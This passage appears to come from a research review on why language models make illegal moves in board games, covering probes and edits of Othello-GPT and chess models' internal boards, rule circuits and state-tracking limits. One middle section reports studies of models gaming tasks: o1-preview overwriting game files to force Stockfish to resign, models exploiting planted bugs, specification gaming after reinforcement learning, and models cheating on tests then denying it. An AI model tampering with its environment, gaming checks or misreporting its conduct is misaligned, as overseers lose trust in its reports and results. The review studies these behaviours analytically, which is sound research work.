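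Karvonen argues that after 20 random moves, a model predicts how a game between two bad players would continue. The rating probe supports this, as it classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Poor play in a strange position is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do better, because it may be partly imitating bad players.

The experiment doesn't support extending this explanation to illegal moves. Lichess prevents all players from making illegal moves, so imitating weak players accounts only for bad moves. Karvonen also chose the strength of the skill edits so that at least 98 per cent of the model's moves stayed legal. An excessively strong edit produced illegal moves and random characters, presumably because it disrupted the network in general.

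### Other architectures and a more structured code

A result from one small network might not hold for other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello transcripts (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5), each with and without earlier training on ordinary text. With only 2,000 random games, between 34 and 77 per cent of the models' top predictions were illegal. With the full collection of games, fewer than 0.1 per cent of each model's top predictions were illegal. Earlier training on text often made the results worse when games were scarce.

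Yuan and Søgaard also had the models generate two moves in a row. They describe this as a test of planning, although a legal second move requires only a correct update after the first. Even with the full collection, error rates were between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. If the second move had been as reliable as the first, the error rate would have been about 0.2 per cent, so the models must have had some trouble continuing from their own moves.

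Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' internal representations by looking for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's. After this alignment, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard seem too generous in calling their results stronger evidence for an internal Othello board than the earlier probes. They compared models trained on 20,000 games, and with that many random games, 24 to 38 per cent of the models' top predictions were still illegal. Models can evidently resemble one another before they learn to follow the rules. The comparison also involved no edits to the activations, so it doesn't show whether any of the seven models uses what it shares with the others. The study is a good replication of the finding that models learn to play legally, but a much weaker one of the finding that they encode the board.

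Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, returned to the original Othello-GPT and asked how its board code is organised. A set of linear probes consists of 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents. Nothing in that list reflects the fact that "D4 is mine" and "D4 is empty" concern the same square, or that D4 is next to D5. Their probe builds this structure in. It learns one vector r for each square s and one vector f for each content c, along with a map that turns the model's activations into a matrix B. Its score for a given square having a given content is

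ℓ(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

B changes with the position, while the square and content vectors stay fixed.

This probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with a general-purpose method gave only 85 per cent accuracy, so the probe's accuracy at this size depends on the division into squares and contents. When Lee and colleagues swapped one content vector for another in B and translated the change back into activations, the model's predictions matched the new board almost perfectly, even with several squares edited at once.

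The square vectors also preserved some of the board's layout, although the training data never described it. About 60 per cent of a square's nearest vectors belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were. Lee and colleagues trained another probe on real positions encoded with random vectors to check whether the layout came from the probe's design or from typical Othello positions. The distance between squares explained 24 per cent of the variation in that probe.

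A shared code for squares would help a model apply rules, because a rule such as "flip the discs in between" is the same everywhere on the board. Lee and colleagues show that the 192 directions can be rewritten in this form, but they don't claim that the network itself stores squares and contents separately or multiplies them together.

### From the board to legality

These findings show more about how models encode the board than about how they apply the rules. The edits do provide some evidence about the validity rule, since a model whose predictions match the legal moves on a board it has never encountered must be doing something equivalent to applying that rule. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual view, which is that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves,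 partly through neurons that respond to particular local patterns.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for a direct signal of legality in an Othello-GPT model. They took transcripts of legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations at that move. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Another sorted moves into four classes: legal, on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and legal only for the opponent. It was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 for guessing.

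These probes read the activations after the illegal move has entered the transcript, so they show that the network registers something unusual about the move, but not that the same information was available when a model chose its own move. Cao and colleagues leave the causal test, pushing the activations towards a particular violation, to future work.

They also had the model play 1,000 complete games by itself, sampling each move in proportion to its probability, and 11.5 per cent of the games contained at least one illegal move. That is about 0.2 per cent per move over 58 moves, roughly twenty times the rate that Li and colleagues reported for the most probable move. Anyone who holds that models represent the board therefore has to explain errors even in the model with the best evidence for an internal board.

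### Which models use the board that a probe finds

Nanda notes that a probe may compute the board itself instead of reading it from the model, or it may find a by-product of some other computation. Comparisons with random networks help rule out the first possibility, as do linear probes, which can compute very little. Only interventions can show that the model uses what the probe finds.

For the Othello-GPT trained on random games, the interventions are convincing evidence that the model uses a representation of the board. Which moves become legal when the disc on D4 changes owner depends on the discs around it, so adding the same "D4 is mine" direction has to make B2 legal in one position and a different square legal in another. It can do so only if later layers combine the edited square with the others, as the representation account requires. This answers the remaining doubt, that the direction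 might raise the probability of certain squares without involving anything like a board. Chawla and colleagues found that such edits also steer models trained on more than one set of rules.

The evidence is also good for Karvonen's two chess models, although the edits were less precise. For the Othello model trained on championship games, a nonlinear probe can recover the board fairly accurately, but attempts to edit the model's representation of it have worked poorly. There is no causal evidence either way for Yuan and Søgaard's seven models. None of these experiments tests a general-purpose model playing with only its ordinary training, and none of the chess edits changed castling or en passant rights.

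Even when the edits work, they show only that the encoded board can control the output, not that it always does, so the weak version of the completion account could still be true. The experimenters also started from positions that the models were handling well and then edited the encoding of a disc or piece. To explain invalid moves, experiments would need to start from positions where a model makes a real mistake.

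### Predictions about real mistakes

If a model makes invalid moves because the board it encodes is wrong, many of those moves should be legal on that board. A fair test also needs a comparison with ordinary positions, because the decoded board in Karvonen's larger model may contain an error in up to a quarter of positions, yet only 0.2 per cent of the model's moves are illegal. Most of those errors must either not lead to illegal moves or be mistakes by the probe, so finding a wrong square when the model makes an illegal move proves little. The error should be on a square that affects whether the move is legal. For instance, if the model moves a rook through a pawn, that pawn should be missing from the decoded board.

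Putting the pawn back should then correct the move, while an equally strong edit to an irrelevant square should not. This is the most direct test of the account because it applies the technique that worked on invented boards to the model's own errors.

Li and colleagues found that their probes read a square less accurately just after its content changed, and again much later, than in between, as if the model were slow to register new information and gradually lost old information. If this account is right, illegal moves should depend more often than legal ones on discs that have just flipped or that flipped long ago.

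These predictions don't apply where a model encodes the board correctly but misapplies the validity rule. In Balogh and Jelasity's adversarial games, most of one chess model's illegal moves were also illegal on its decoded board. This result therefore counts against the idea that wrong boards cause most mistakes, but not against the whole account. To explain those moves, defenders of the account would have to find the faulty rule.

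## The view that models choose to break the rules

A model that encodes the board correctly can still make an illegal move because it misapplies a rule or, according to the choice account, because it selects the illegal move over a legal one.

Experiments can test this view only if "choice" is defined. A model chooses an illegal move if it encodes a legal alternative, encodes its own move as illegal, and selects differently when its goals or incentives change. This definition doesn't require the model to have desires in the human sense. Suppose a model plays 4.Bxf7+ with its bishop on b5. It probably encodes a legal alternative, since almost any trained model would give some probability to a retreat such as Ba4. But if it represents the bishop as being on c4, it doesn't encode the capture as illegal, so it hasn't chosen to break a rule. It also hasn't chosen to break a rule if it encodes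 the capture as illegal but plays it because the string is familiar, whatever the incentives.

A model that chooses to break the rules might be imitating a weak or careless player, putting winning above the rules, or trying to deceive its opponent. If it is imitating a careless player, its illegal moves would often gain nothing. If it puts winning first, its illegal moves should help it when they are accepted. If it is trying to deceive, its illegal moves should depend on whether anyone is likely to notice.

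### Playing the part of a careless player

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as a language model playing a character. A text at the start of its input, hidden from the user, introduces the character, such as a helpful assistant. The model continues as that character plausibly would, and the conversation can gradually change the character. The model doesn't settle on one character in advance. Similarly, when a chatbot playing twenty questions reveals the object it was "thinking of" and the user regenerates the answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

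On this view, a model given a transcript full of blunders continues it as a bad player would. Karvonen's skill variable is evidence that chess models do something like this, but his models were trained on games without any illegal moves. A general-purpose model's training text may well include beginners' mistakes and stories about cheats, so the model could have learned to imitate a player who breaks the rules. If it answers questions as an expert but plays as a novice, that would also explain how it can state a rule and then break it.

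Shanahan and colleagues also suggest ways to distinguish role-played deception from other errors. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say that France are the champions. It would give much the same answer every time, like a person with a sincere but outdated belief, while a model that is making things up would vary its answers. If an experimenter repeatedly samples a chess model that has misplaced a bishop, its moves should keep fitting the same wrong board. A model playing a careless character should make fewer illegal moves in the same position when the character changes. Shanahan and colleagues mainly discuss models before fine-tuning, the further training that turns them into commercial chatbots, and say its effect on their argument is unclear.

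The closest experiment on roles and ordinary illegal moves uses Ludo, in which players roll a die to race four pieces around a track. In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) gave six models the position and the rules but no list of legal moves. They tested a neutral prompt and four personas: aggressive, greedy, safe and unforgiving. They break down illegal moves for the neutral prompt, where rates ranged from below 1 per cent for DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku to 39 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B.

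The errors of one model, Qwen-Plus, look more like trouble with a particular rule than like carelessness. It chose an illegal move in 43 per cent of positions where the roll would carry a piece past the finish, which Ludo forbids, but in only 3 per cent of positions with a blocked piece and in none of the other nine categories. A model playing a careless character would probably make more varied errors.

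None of the personas was a careless player or a beginner, so the experiment doesn't test the imitation version directly. The personas also had weak effects on the choice between legal moves, and these were sometimes the opposite of what the prompt asked for. When Jain and Kumar told Claude 3.5 Haiku to play safely, it captured a piece instead of moving to safety 88 per cent of the time, up from 66 per cent under the neutral prompt.

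### Reasoning models that tampered with a chess game

The best evidence that models put winning above the rules comes from a February 2025 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. As TIME reported, the researchers asked seven models to beat Stockfish, which none of them could do by playing normally. The models entered their moves through a command line, which also gave them access to the software running the game. They wrote out their reasoning in a scratchpad that the researchers could read.

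Fortune (2025) describes some models that used the chess engine Stockfish to find their moves and others that overwrote the game's files. The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025.

| Model | Behaviour in the February 2025 study |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | Tried to cheat in 37% of trials without a hint, and succeeded in 6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Tried to cheat in 11% of trials without a hint, and never succeeded |
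| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tried to cheat only after a hint |
| o1, o3-mini | Did not cheat |

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that the hint told a model that normal play would not succeed, and also lists o3 among the models that tampered. The rates are approximate because companies change their models without notice. In Palisade's preliminary tests, o1-preview cheated more often, but the rate later dropped and the researchers left those results out.

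In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position so that its opponent resigned. This comes close to fitting the definition of choice, because the model could have continued with legal moves, distinguished winning from winning fairly, and changed its approach when it was losing. The hint's effect on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is further evidence that goals matter, although telling a model that normal play is hopeless may also give it an idea it would not otherwise have had.

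A critic can object that the task was ambiguous, because a model that is given a command line and asked to defeat a chess program may treat the computer as part of the puzzle. This objection casts doubt on whether o1-preview broke the rules of its task, but not on whether it selected its actions to win.

### Later experiments on cheating to win

*Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) varied the role assigned by the prompt in a similar test with tic-tac-toe. Three models received a written description of a game in which the opponent threatened to complete two lines and no single move could block both. The models stated what they would do. Without a role, none proposed editing the game's files. When the prompt called the model a player who always finds "a creative way to win", the models proposed an edit in 77.3 per cent of responses. The rate was 44.7 per cent when the prompt called the player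 evil and 42.0 per cent when it said that the player would do anything to succeed.

The prompt had an especially large effect on o3-mini, which proposed an edit 6 per cent of the time when told only to win and 80 per cent of the time when asked for creativity. These results show that the role a model is given can change how often it proposes to tamper. They are weaker evidence that models are willing to break rules, because the description listed editing files as an available action and no model carried out an edit.

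*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour closer to ordinary illegal moves. The researchers planted a bug in each of five text-based puzzles so that certain illegal moves would work. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player could place a larger disk on a smaller one, which greatly shortens the solution. The models could discover the bug by reading the game's code. The 12 models used a bug at least once in an average of 34.8 per cent of three-game runs, ranging from 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus.

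Some of these illegal moves may have been mistakes. In other games, Roth and colleagues hid a file containing the answer and recorded whether the model read it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-4-31B never did, yet they triggered the planted bugs in 28, 40 and 36 per cent of runs respectively. They may have been willing to break a rule of the game but not to look up the answer, or they may not have found the file. Or they may have made ordinary errors that the altered program accepted.

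Roth and colleagues think that most of the cheating was deliberate, partly because models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them and partly because a model that had cheated once almost always did so again. The written reasoning is good evidence where it exists. The repetition comes from a Wordle experiment in which models read the hidden answer, so it is weak evidence about illegal moves. Repeated illegal moves would also be ambiguous, because a model that makes one by mistake and sees the program accept it has reason to think the move is legal.

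The rate of cheating also rose with the difficulty of the puzzle and fell when the prompt told models to follow the rules. Harder puzzles also produce more honest mistakes, so the effect of difficulty doesn't show whether models chose to break the rules. The effect of the instruction is stronger evidence of choice, but the models in that experiment could cheat by either exploiting a bug or reading the answer, and the combined rate doesn't show which of these became less common.

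Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, may make models more likely to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after this training. In eight settings, none of them a board game, it raised the rate of unintended shortcuts by 32 to 170 per cent. Telling the models not to use a specific shortcut reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

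The rates from 2025 don't describe the newest models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra downloaded and ran a leading human-written program during a StarCraft tournament, so a low rate in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

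### Why an ordinary illegal move is different

To tamper with a game, a model usually has to find the relevant file, work out what it does, and make a change that helps it win, which is hard to do by accident. An illegal chess move takes only one output, and a model can also produce one by mistake if it loses track of where a piece is or repeats a familiar string.

The incentives differ too. Let p be a model's chance of winning after its best legal move and w its chance after an illegal move that the program accepts. Let a be the chance that the program accepts the illegal move, and r the chance of winning if it doesn't. A model that cares only about winning should try the illegal move when

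a·w + (1 − a)·r > p

If an illegal move forfeits the game, r is zero. With p = 0.3 and w = 0.9, the attempt is worthwhile only if the probability that the program accepts it is greater than one-third. Chess software normally checks every move, so legal play usually gives a model a much better chance of winning. The exception is a hopeless position, where p is close to zero and even a small chance of success is worth taking.

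Many experiments let the model try again after a rejected move. If a rejected move carries no penalty, r equals p, and any illegal move that would improve the model's chances is worth trying. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains that Kaggle's Game Arena allows three retries in each chess position and declares the game lost after a fourth failure. A model optimizing only for winning might try illegal moves on its early attempts there, but it should play a legal move on the last one.

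Some models make illegal moves even when they lose a turn for each one. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) reports that two small models, answering in free text, made invalid moves in about 98 per cent of their decisions in a new strategy game and won no games. For one model, 75 per cent of the invalid moves were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city, although the prompt stated the rule against it. A desire to win can't explain this behaviour. Larger models make fewer such errors, but Pleiss and colleagues found that GPT-5, with moderate reasoning, still proposed illegal moves in more than 10 per cent of unfamiliar chess positions, even though unfamiliarity by itself gives a model no reason to cheat.

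Giving models a list of the legal moves nearly eliminates illegal ones, as *ChessArena* (2025) reports for chess. In the card game of *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), Gemma-4-31B had such a list and named an illegal move in only 21 of 135,319 decisions, while Qwen3-30B never named one. The program replaced each illegal move with a random legal one, so attempting one carried little penalty. If the models had been choosing to break the rules, the list should have made little difference, because it gives them information without changing their goal. A defender of the imitation version could reply that the list also makes the model act as a more careful player, but the simpler explanation is that models without the list often fail to work out which moves are legal.

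### Deceiving the opponent

A model intends to deceive with an illegal move only if it encodes the move as illegal and plays it to make someone believe it is legal. There is good evidence that models can make deceptive statements when a game calls for them. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), all 38 models tested lied at least once in a game of hidden roles. But lying about one's role is part of such a game, so this doesn't show that a model would misrepresent a chess move.

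Tests by the UK AI Security Institute support this view more strongly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that denies having made an illegal chess move may similarly be hiding what it did. It may also still be representing the board incorrectly, in which case it would defend the move without trying to deceive.

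A model's silence about breaking a rule is also ambiguous. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, let models announce an action and then act differently in private. The models broke their promises in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and most of the models did so without stating that they were breaking a promise. They may have known and not said so, or they may not have connected the action with the promise.

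Shanahan and colleagues propose exposing a deceptive character by varying what its listener knows. A dishonest car dealer, for instance, would lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it. In chess, an experimenter could tell a model either that a program checks every move or that its opponent is a beginner playing without a board. A deceptive model should make more illegal moves against the beginner, while a model that has lost track of the position should make about as many in both cases.

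### Tests of ordinary illegal moves

No published study appears to have varied the penalty for ordinary illegal moves in a fixed set of positions. Outside games, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks with different warnings. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent under the harshest prompt, which threatened automatic failure and listed the forbidden actions. However, four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. Roth and colleagues found that promises of reward and threats of punishment or replacement made little difference in their puzzles.

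Even if a model made clearly fewer illegal chess moves under a harsher penalty, that wouldn't prove it had been choosing to make them, since a warning could make it check its moves more carefully. A more informative test would be to tell the model that the program will accept any move. A model willing to break the rules to win should then make more illegal moves, and they should be useful ones, such as capturing the queen with a piece that can't reach it. A model that makes illegal moves by mistake has no reason to change in this way. The experimenter should still instruct the model to follow the rules of chess, because otherwise it could reasonably conclude that it is playing a different game.

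To test the imitation version, the experimenter would have the model play the same positions as a master, a careless beginner and a cheat, and with no assigned role. If the model made illegal moves more often as a cheat, that would show only that it can break rules on request. The comparison between the master role and no role is more important. If the master role removed most of the illegal moves without making the model reason for longer, that would suggest that the model had been playing below its ability. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tells models that they are professional chess players and lets them request the legal moves before moving. An illegal move made just after the model read that list would be stronger evidence of a choice than one made without it.

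The remaining test is to ask the model whether a move is legal before and after it plays, and no published study appears to have done this either. Asking beforehand could prevent the error, so the experimenter should ask one copy of the model and have another play from the same transcript. If the first copy reliably says Bxf7+ is illegal and the second plays it anyway, the model has the information needed to avoid the move, though it may not have used it when playing. The move would count as a choice only if incentives also affected whether the model played it. If the model judges the move correctly only afterwards, the evidence is weaker, regardless of what introspection experiments show about models' reports on themselves.

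## How trained models carry out the rules

Knowing how a model normally gets from the transcript to a legal move helps explain its illegal ones. Researchers have traced much of this process in small Othello models, especially Othello-GPT, and found it less orderly than a program that updates a board and then looks up the legal moves.

### Sixty moves in eight layers

Othello-GPT can't follow a transcript as a person would, by keeping a board and flipping discs after each move, because each of its layers can use only what lower layers computed for the current and earlier moves. If the network finishes computing the board position that follows move 29 in its sixth layer, only the seventh and eighth layers can use that position when processing move 30. So if it also finishes the next position in its sixth layer, it has to do so without the finished position from the move before.

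An eight-layer network that used one layer to update the board for each move could track only eight moves. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, call this method the sequential algorithm and describe a faster one. They trained language models to track the order of a set of objects through a series of reshuffles. Two reshuffles in a row are equivalent to one, so a network can combine neighbouring reshuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. After l layers it has covered 2ˡ reshuffles, so 60 would take six layers. The researchers found that their models learned either this method or a variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

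Othello-GPT probably can't use the same shortcut. Two reshuffles of five objects always combine into one of 120 possible reshuffles, which a network can easily store. Two Othello moves don't combine into a single fixed change to the board, because the discs they flip depend on the position.

Approximating the board takes little computation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how well the contents of an Othello square can be predicted without working out any flips, using facts such as which player placed a disc there and how many moves ago. A nonlinear probe for black, white and empty squares had an accuracy of 0.89, but this closed only 45 per cent of the gap between such predictions and the best attainable accuracy. The evidence that Othello-GPT computes flips is stronger when discs are labelled "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

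The network can also compute partial results at earlier moves for use at later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares a normal Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training optimizes the computation at each move only for predicting the next move. The myopic model trained less stably, predicted moves less well and represented the board much more weakly.

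### How much depth exact tracking needs

Complexity theory gives some idea of what a network with a fixed number of layers can track. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, consider a chess position with a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Black can swap the pieces on a8 and c8 in six moves (a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8 and a6a8) while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Because UCI notation gives the squares but not the pieces, a model must combine all the swaps in a long series to know whether the rook is back on a8.

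Combining reshuffles of five objects is among the hardest problems in the complexity class NC¹. Fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, roughly those that can be solved in a fixed number of highly parallel steps. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can track arbitrarily long chess games in UCI notation. Merrill and colleagues add that standard notation, which names the piece, may make the task easier.

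This theorem doesn't stop an eight-layer network from tracking Othello exactly, because an Othello game has at most 60 moves. For games of limited length, the question is how many layers are enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that, for any process with a fixed, finite set of states, a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can handle n updates. For 60 updates, that is 29 layers. Their construction may not be the most economical one, so they also trained transformers of various depths to track reshuffles of five objects. Like Othello-GPT, these networks had 512 numbers per position. The depth d that they needed to stay at least 95 per cent accurate up to the nth reshuffle was about

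d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

By this formula, eight layers are enough for about 31 reshuffles, and 60 reshuffles would take about 13 layers. Yet Othello-GPT almost always picks a legal move, even late in the game. Either Othello is easier to track than reshuffled objects, or the network can choose legal moves without tracking the board exactly.

Othello may be easier to track than chess. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking tasks into four levels of increasing difficulty by comparing them to operations on a program's variables. Tasks at the first level set a variable once, those at the second replace its value, those at the third compute the new value from the old, and those at the fourth copy or swap values between variables. Exchanging chess pieces belongs to the fourth level. Flipping an Othello disc looks more like replacing a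 value, since the disc takes the mover's colour whatever happened to it before, although which discs flip depends on the rest of the board. Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels but got worse on the last two as the sequences grew longer.

What a transformer can compute in principle may also differ from what it learns. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes two tracking tasks with nearly the same structure. Transformers readily generalize to longer inputs on only one of them, and the paper notes that existing theory can't explain the difference.

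In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) tested this more directly by training networks on 10 million human chess games to output the full state after every move, including castling and en passant rights. They compared transformers with three kinds of recurrent network, which carry a running summary from each move to the next and so don't face the same depth limit. With one or two layers, the transformers did much worse than the recurrent networks. With six layers, all four kinds got the whole state right in at least 99.95 per cent of positions from human games and 96.6 per cent of positions from random games of the same lengths.

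Six layers are therefore enough to track a chess position almost exactly over a game of ordinary length. But Walker and Lyons gave their networks the correct state after every move during training. Othello-GPT is trained only on the moves, so its training rewards an accurate board only as far as that helps it predict the next move.

### Many small rules at once

The most detailed explanation of how Othello-GPT carries out the rules is that it applies many simple heuristics in parallel, each of which depends on a few squares and is usually right. This "bag of heuristics" explanation was proposed in 2024, and Singh and colleagues later extended it. The 2024 work traced one heuristic to a single neuron in the second layer. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 both hold discs, the neuron shifts the model's internal representation of the board towards B4, C4 and D4 all belonging to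 the opponent.

This is usually a good guess. A4 is at the edge of the board, and a player often moves there to trap discs on B4 and C4 against another disc on D4. But the neuron checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied. If the opponent's move was legal because of a diagonal line instead, the disc on B4 may not have flipped. The rule then gives the wrong owner for that disc, a mistake that later layers corrected in the cases the researchers examined. They also saw the decoded contents of squares change back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding up many imperfect guesses.

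The guesses usually add up to the right answer. Cao and colleagues took 1,000 positions in which one legal move would flip a certain disc and another would not. After each move, they used a probe to estimate the odds that the disc belonged to one player rather than the other. The odds after the two moves differed by a factor of about a million, in the direction the rules require.

The network seems to find legal moves in a more exact way. A player may move to G1, for example, if G2 holds an opposing disc and G3 one of the player's own, or if G2 and G3 both hold opposing discs and G4 one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns on an Othello board. The 2024 study looked for neurons that respond whenever one of the patterns for a particular square is present, and not otherwise. It scored them with F1, a measure that equals 1 when a neuron has no misses or false alarms. Neurons in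 the fifth to seventh layers with scores above 0.99 covered 75.2 per cent of the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6 per cent when the cutoff was lowered to 0.9 and neurons that serve more than one square were included.

Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its square by an average of 1.5 per cent and hardly affected other squares. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability of its square by 15 per cent. The researchers suggest that these last-layer neurons lower the probability of legal moves. Each move in the training games is a random legal move, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

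They also conjectured that the network's rare illegal moves come from unusual positions that its rules don't handle well, but they did not test this. Gaps in coverage can't be the whole explanation, because a network that lacks a neuron for some pattern should overlook a legal move rather than play an illegal one. For an illegal move to rank first, something must wrongly raise its score, such as a pattern neuron that fires when its pattern is absent or a rule like the one for A4 that leaves an error in the encoded board.

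Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how strongly the neuron would respond, using a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. With no more than four questions on any path, the trees explained over 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

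They then tested whether the neurons do what the trees imply. For each square, they chose a target pattern and a comparison pattern, either of which would make the square legal, and switched off the neurons that respond to the target pattern. Outside the central 16 squares, the model's probability for the square fell by an average of 0.062 when the target pattern made it legal and by 0.031 when the comparison pattern did. The probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the target cases and 0.76 per cent of the comparison cases.

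The neurons are fairly specific, but in about two-thirds of the target cases, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways to predict moves. They also mention circuits that Jim Maar described in 2025, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and don't follow rules of this kind.

Another of their experiments is relevant to the concern that a probe might read a different copy of the board from the one the model uses. After they deleted the directions that encode a square's content in the sixth layer, a new linear probe trained on what was left did no better than guessing. Othello-GPT therefore doesn't seem to have a second linear copy of the board at that depth, although the experiment can't rule out a nonlinear one.

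### When local checks amount to an algorithm

Othello-GPT could have learned the rules even if its parts look like a large stock of tricks, because any fast parallel computation looks like this up close. In a circuit that adds two numbers in a few parallel steps, each gate combines only a few digits, and no single gate performs recognisable addition. Similarly, an ordinary program for finding legal Othello moves checks one line of squares after another. If it made all the checks at once, someone who saw only the checks could mistake them for a bag of heuristics.

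A better test is whether a short description generates all the parts. Theorists impose a similar condition. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal prefer constructions that repeat the same layers for inputs of any length, because a model of computation that allows a completely different network for each length can be unrealistically powerful.

Othello-GPT does better on this test when it finds legal moves than when it updates the board. All 1,036 patterns follow from the validity rule, which requires a line of opposing discs between the empty square and one of the player's own discs. A network with an accurate neuron for every pattern would apply that rule exactly. The A4 rule isn't a special case of the update rule in this way, because it leaves out a required condition. It is a statistical regularity, as one would expect from the completion account. But it is a regularity about discs on squares,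 and according to the strong version of that account, the model's output doesn't depend on those.

The network seems to have learned these patterns separately for each square, even if they are together equivalent to the validity rule. It could therefore apply the rule correctly in one corner of the board and incorrectly in another, which a person who understood the rule would be unlikely to do. If Othello-GPT's illegal moves kept involving the same squares and lines in otherwise different games, that would be good evidence that faulty local rules cause those moves.

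### Encoding which rules are in force

When a model has learned only one game, it is hard to separate its encoding of the rules from its encoding of the board. Chawla and colleagues could separate the two in networks they trained on two games at once. A move in NoMidFlip flips only the outermost trapped discs, so a transcript that is legal in both NoMidFlip and ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, can lead to a different board in each.

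These networks mostly shared one model across games instead of keeping a separate model of each. The directions that encode discs in Classic and NoMidFlip were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical) in the early and late layers. When Chawla and colleagues edited a network's internal representation of the board in one game, directions from the other game's probe worked nearly as well as those from the game's own probe.

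They also trained one network on both Classic and a version of it in which every token stood for a different square. The two sets of directions had a similarity of only 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after a rotation, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. A single rotation also converted the network's activations for one version into activations it could use to predict moves in the other. The network had evidently learned the same structure twice, once for each assignment of tokens to squares.

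The network trained on Classic and NoMidFlip uses a shared board for both games and tells them apart using a signal for the current game. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, and an MLP, which processes each position by itself. The signal was weak in the first three layers. The fourth layer's MLP made it about five times stronger, and head 5, an attention head in the fifth layer, passed it to that layer's MLP. Silencing head 5 reduced the signal by 1.77, about ten times as much as silencing the next most important head in that layer.

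The fourth layer's MLP output pointed strongly towards the correct game's version of a square when the two games' rules disagreed about that square, and hardly at all when they agreed.

In the key test, Chawla and colleagues steered this circuit on transcripts that were legal in both games, so the moves did not reveal which game was being played. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one game, they measured the share that went to moves legal only in Classic. The share was 0.48 without steering. Steering the circuit towards Classic raised it to 0.68, and steering it towards NoMidFlip cut it to 0.01. Steering the next most important head in the fifth layer, with a direction learned for that head, did not change the share.

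This is evidence that the network encodes which rules are in force, because the transcript was the same in every condition and only the edit could have changed the predictions. Editing this circuit changed which game's moves the network favoured across many different transcripts, whereas editing a disc changes what is legal on only one part of the board. The control edit failed, so editing just any part of the fifth layer is not enough to produce this effect.

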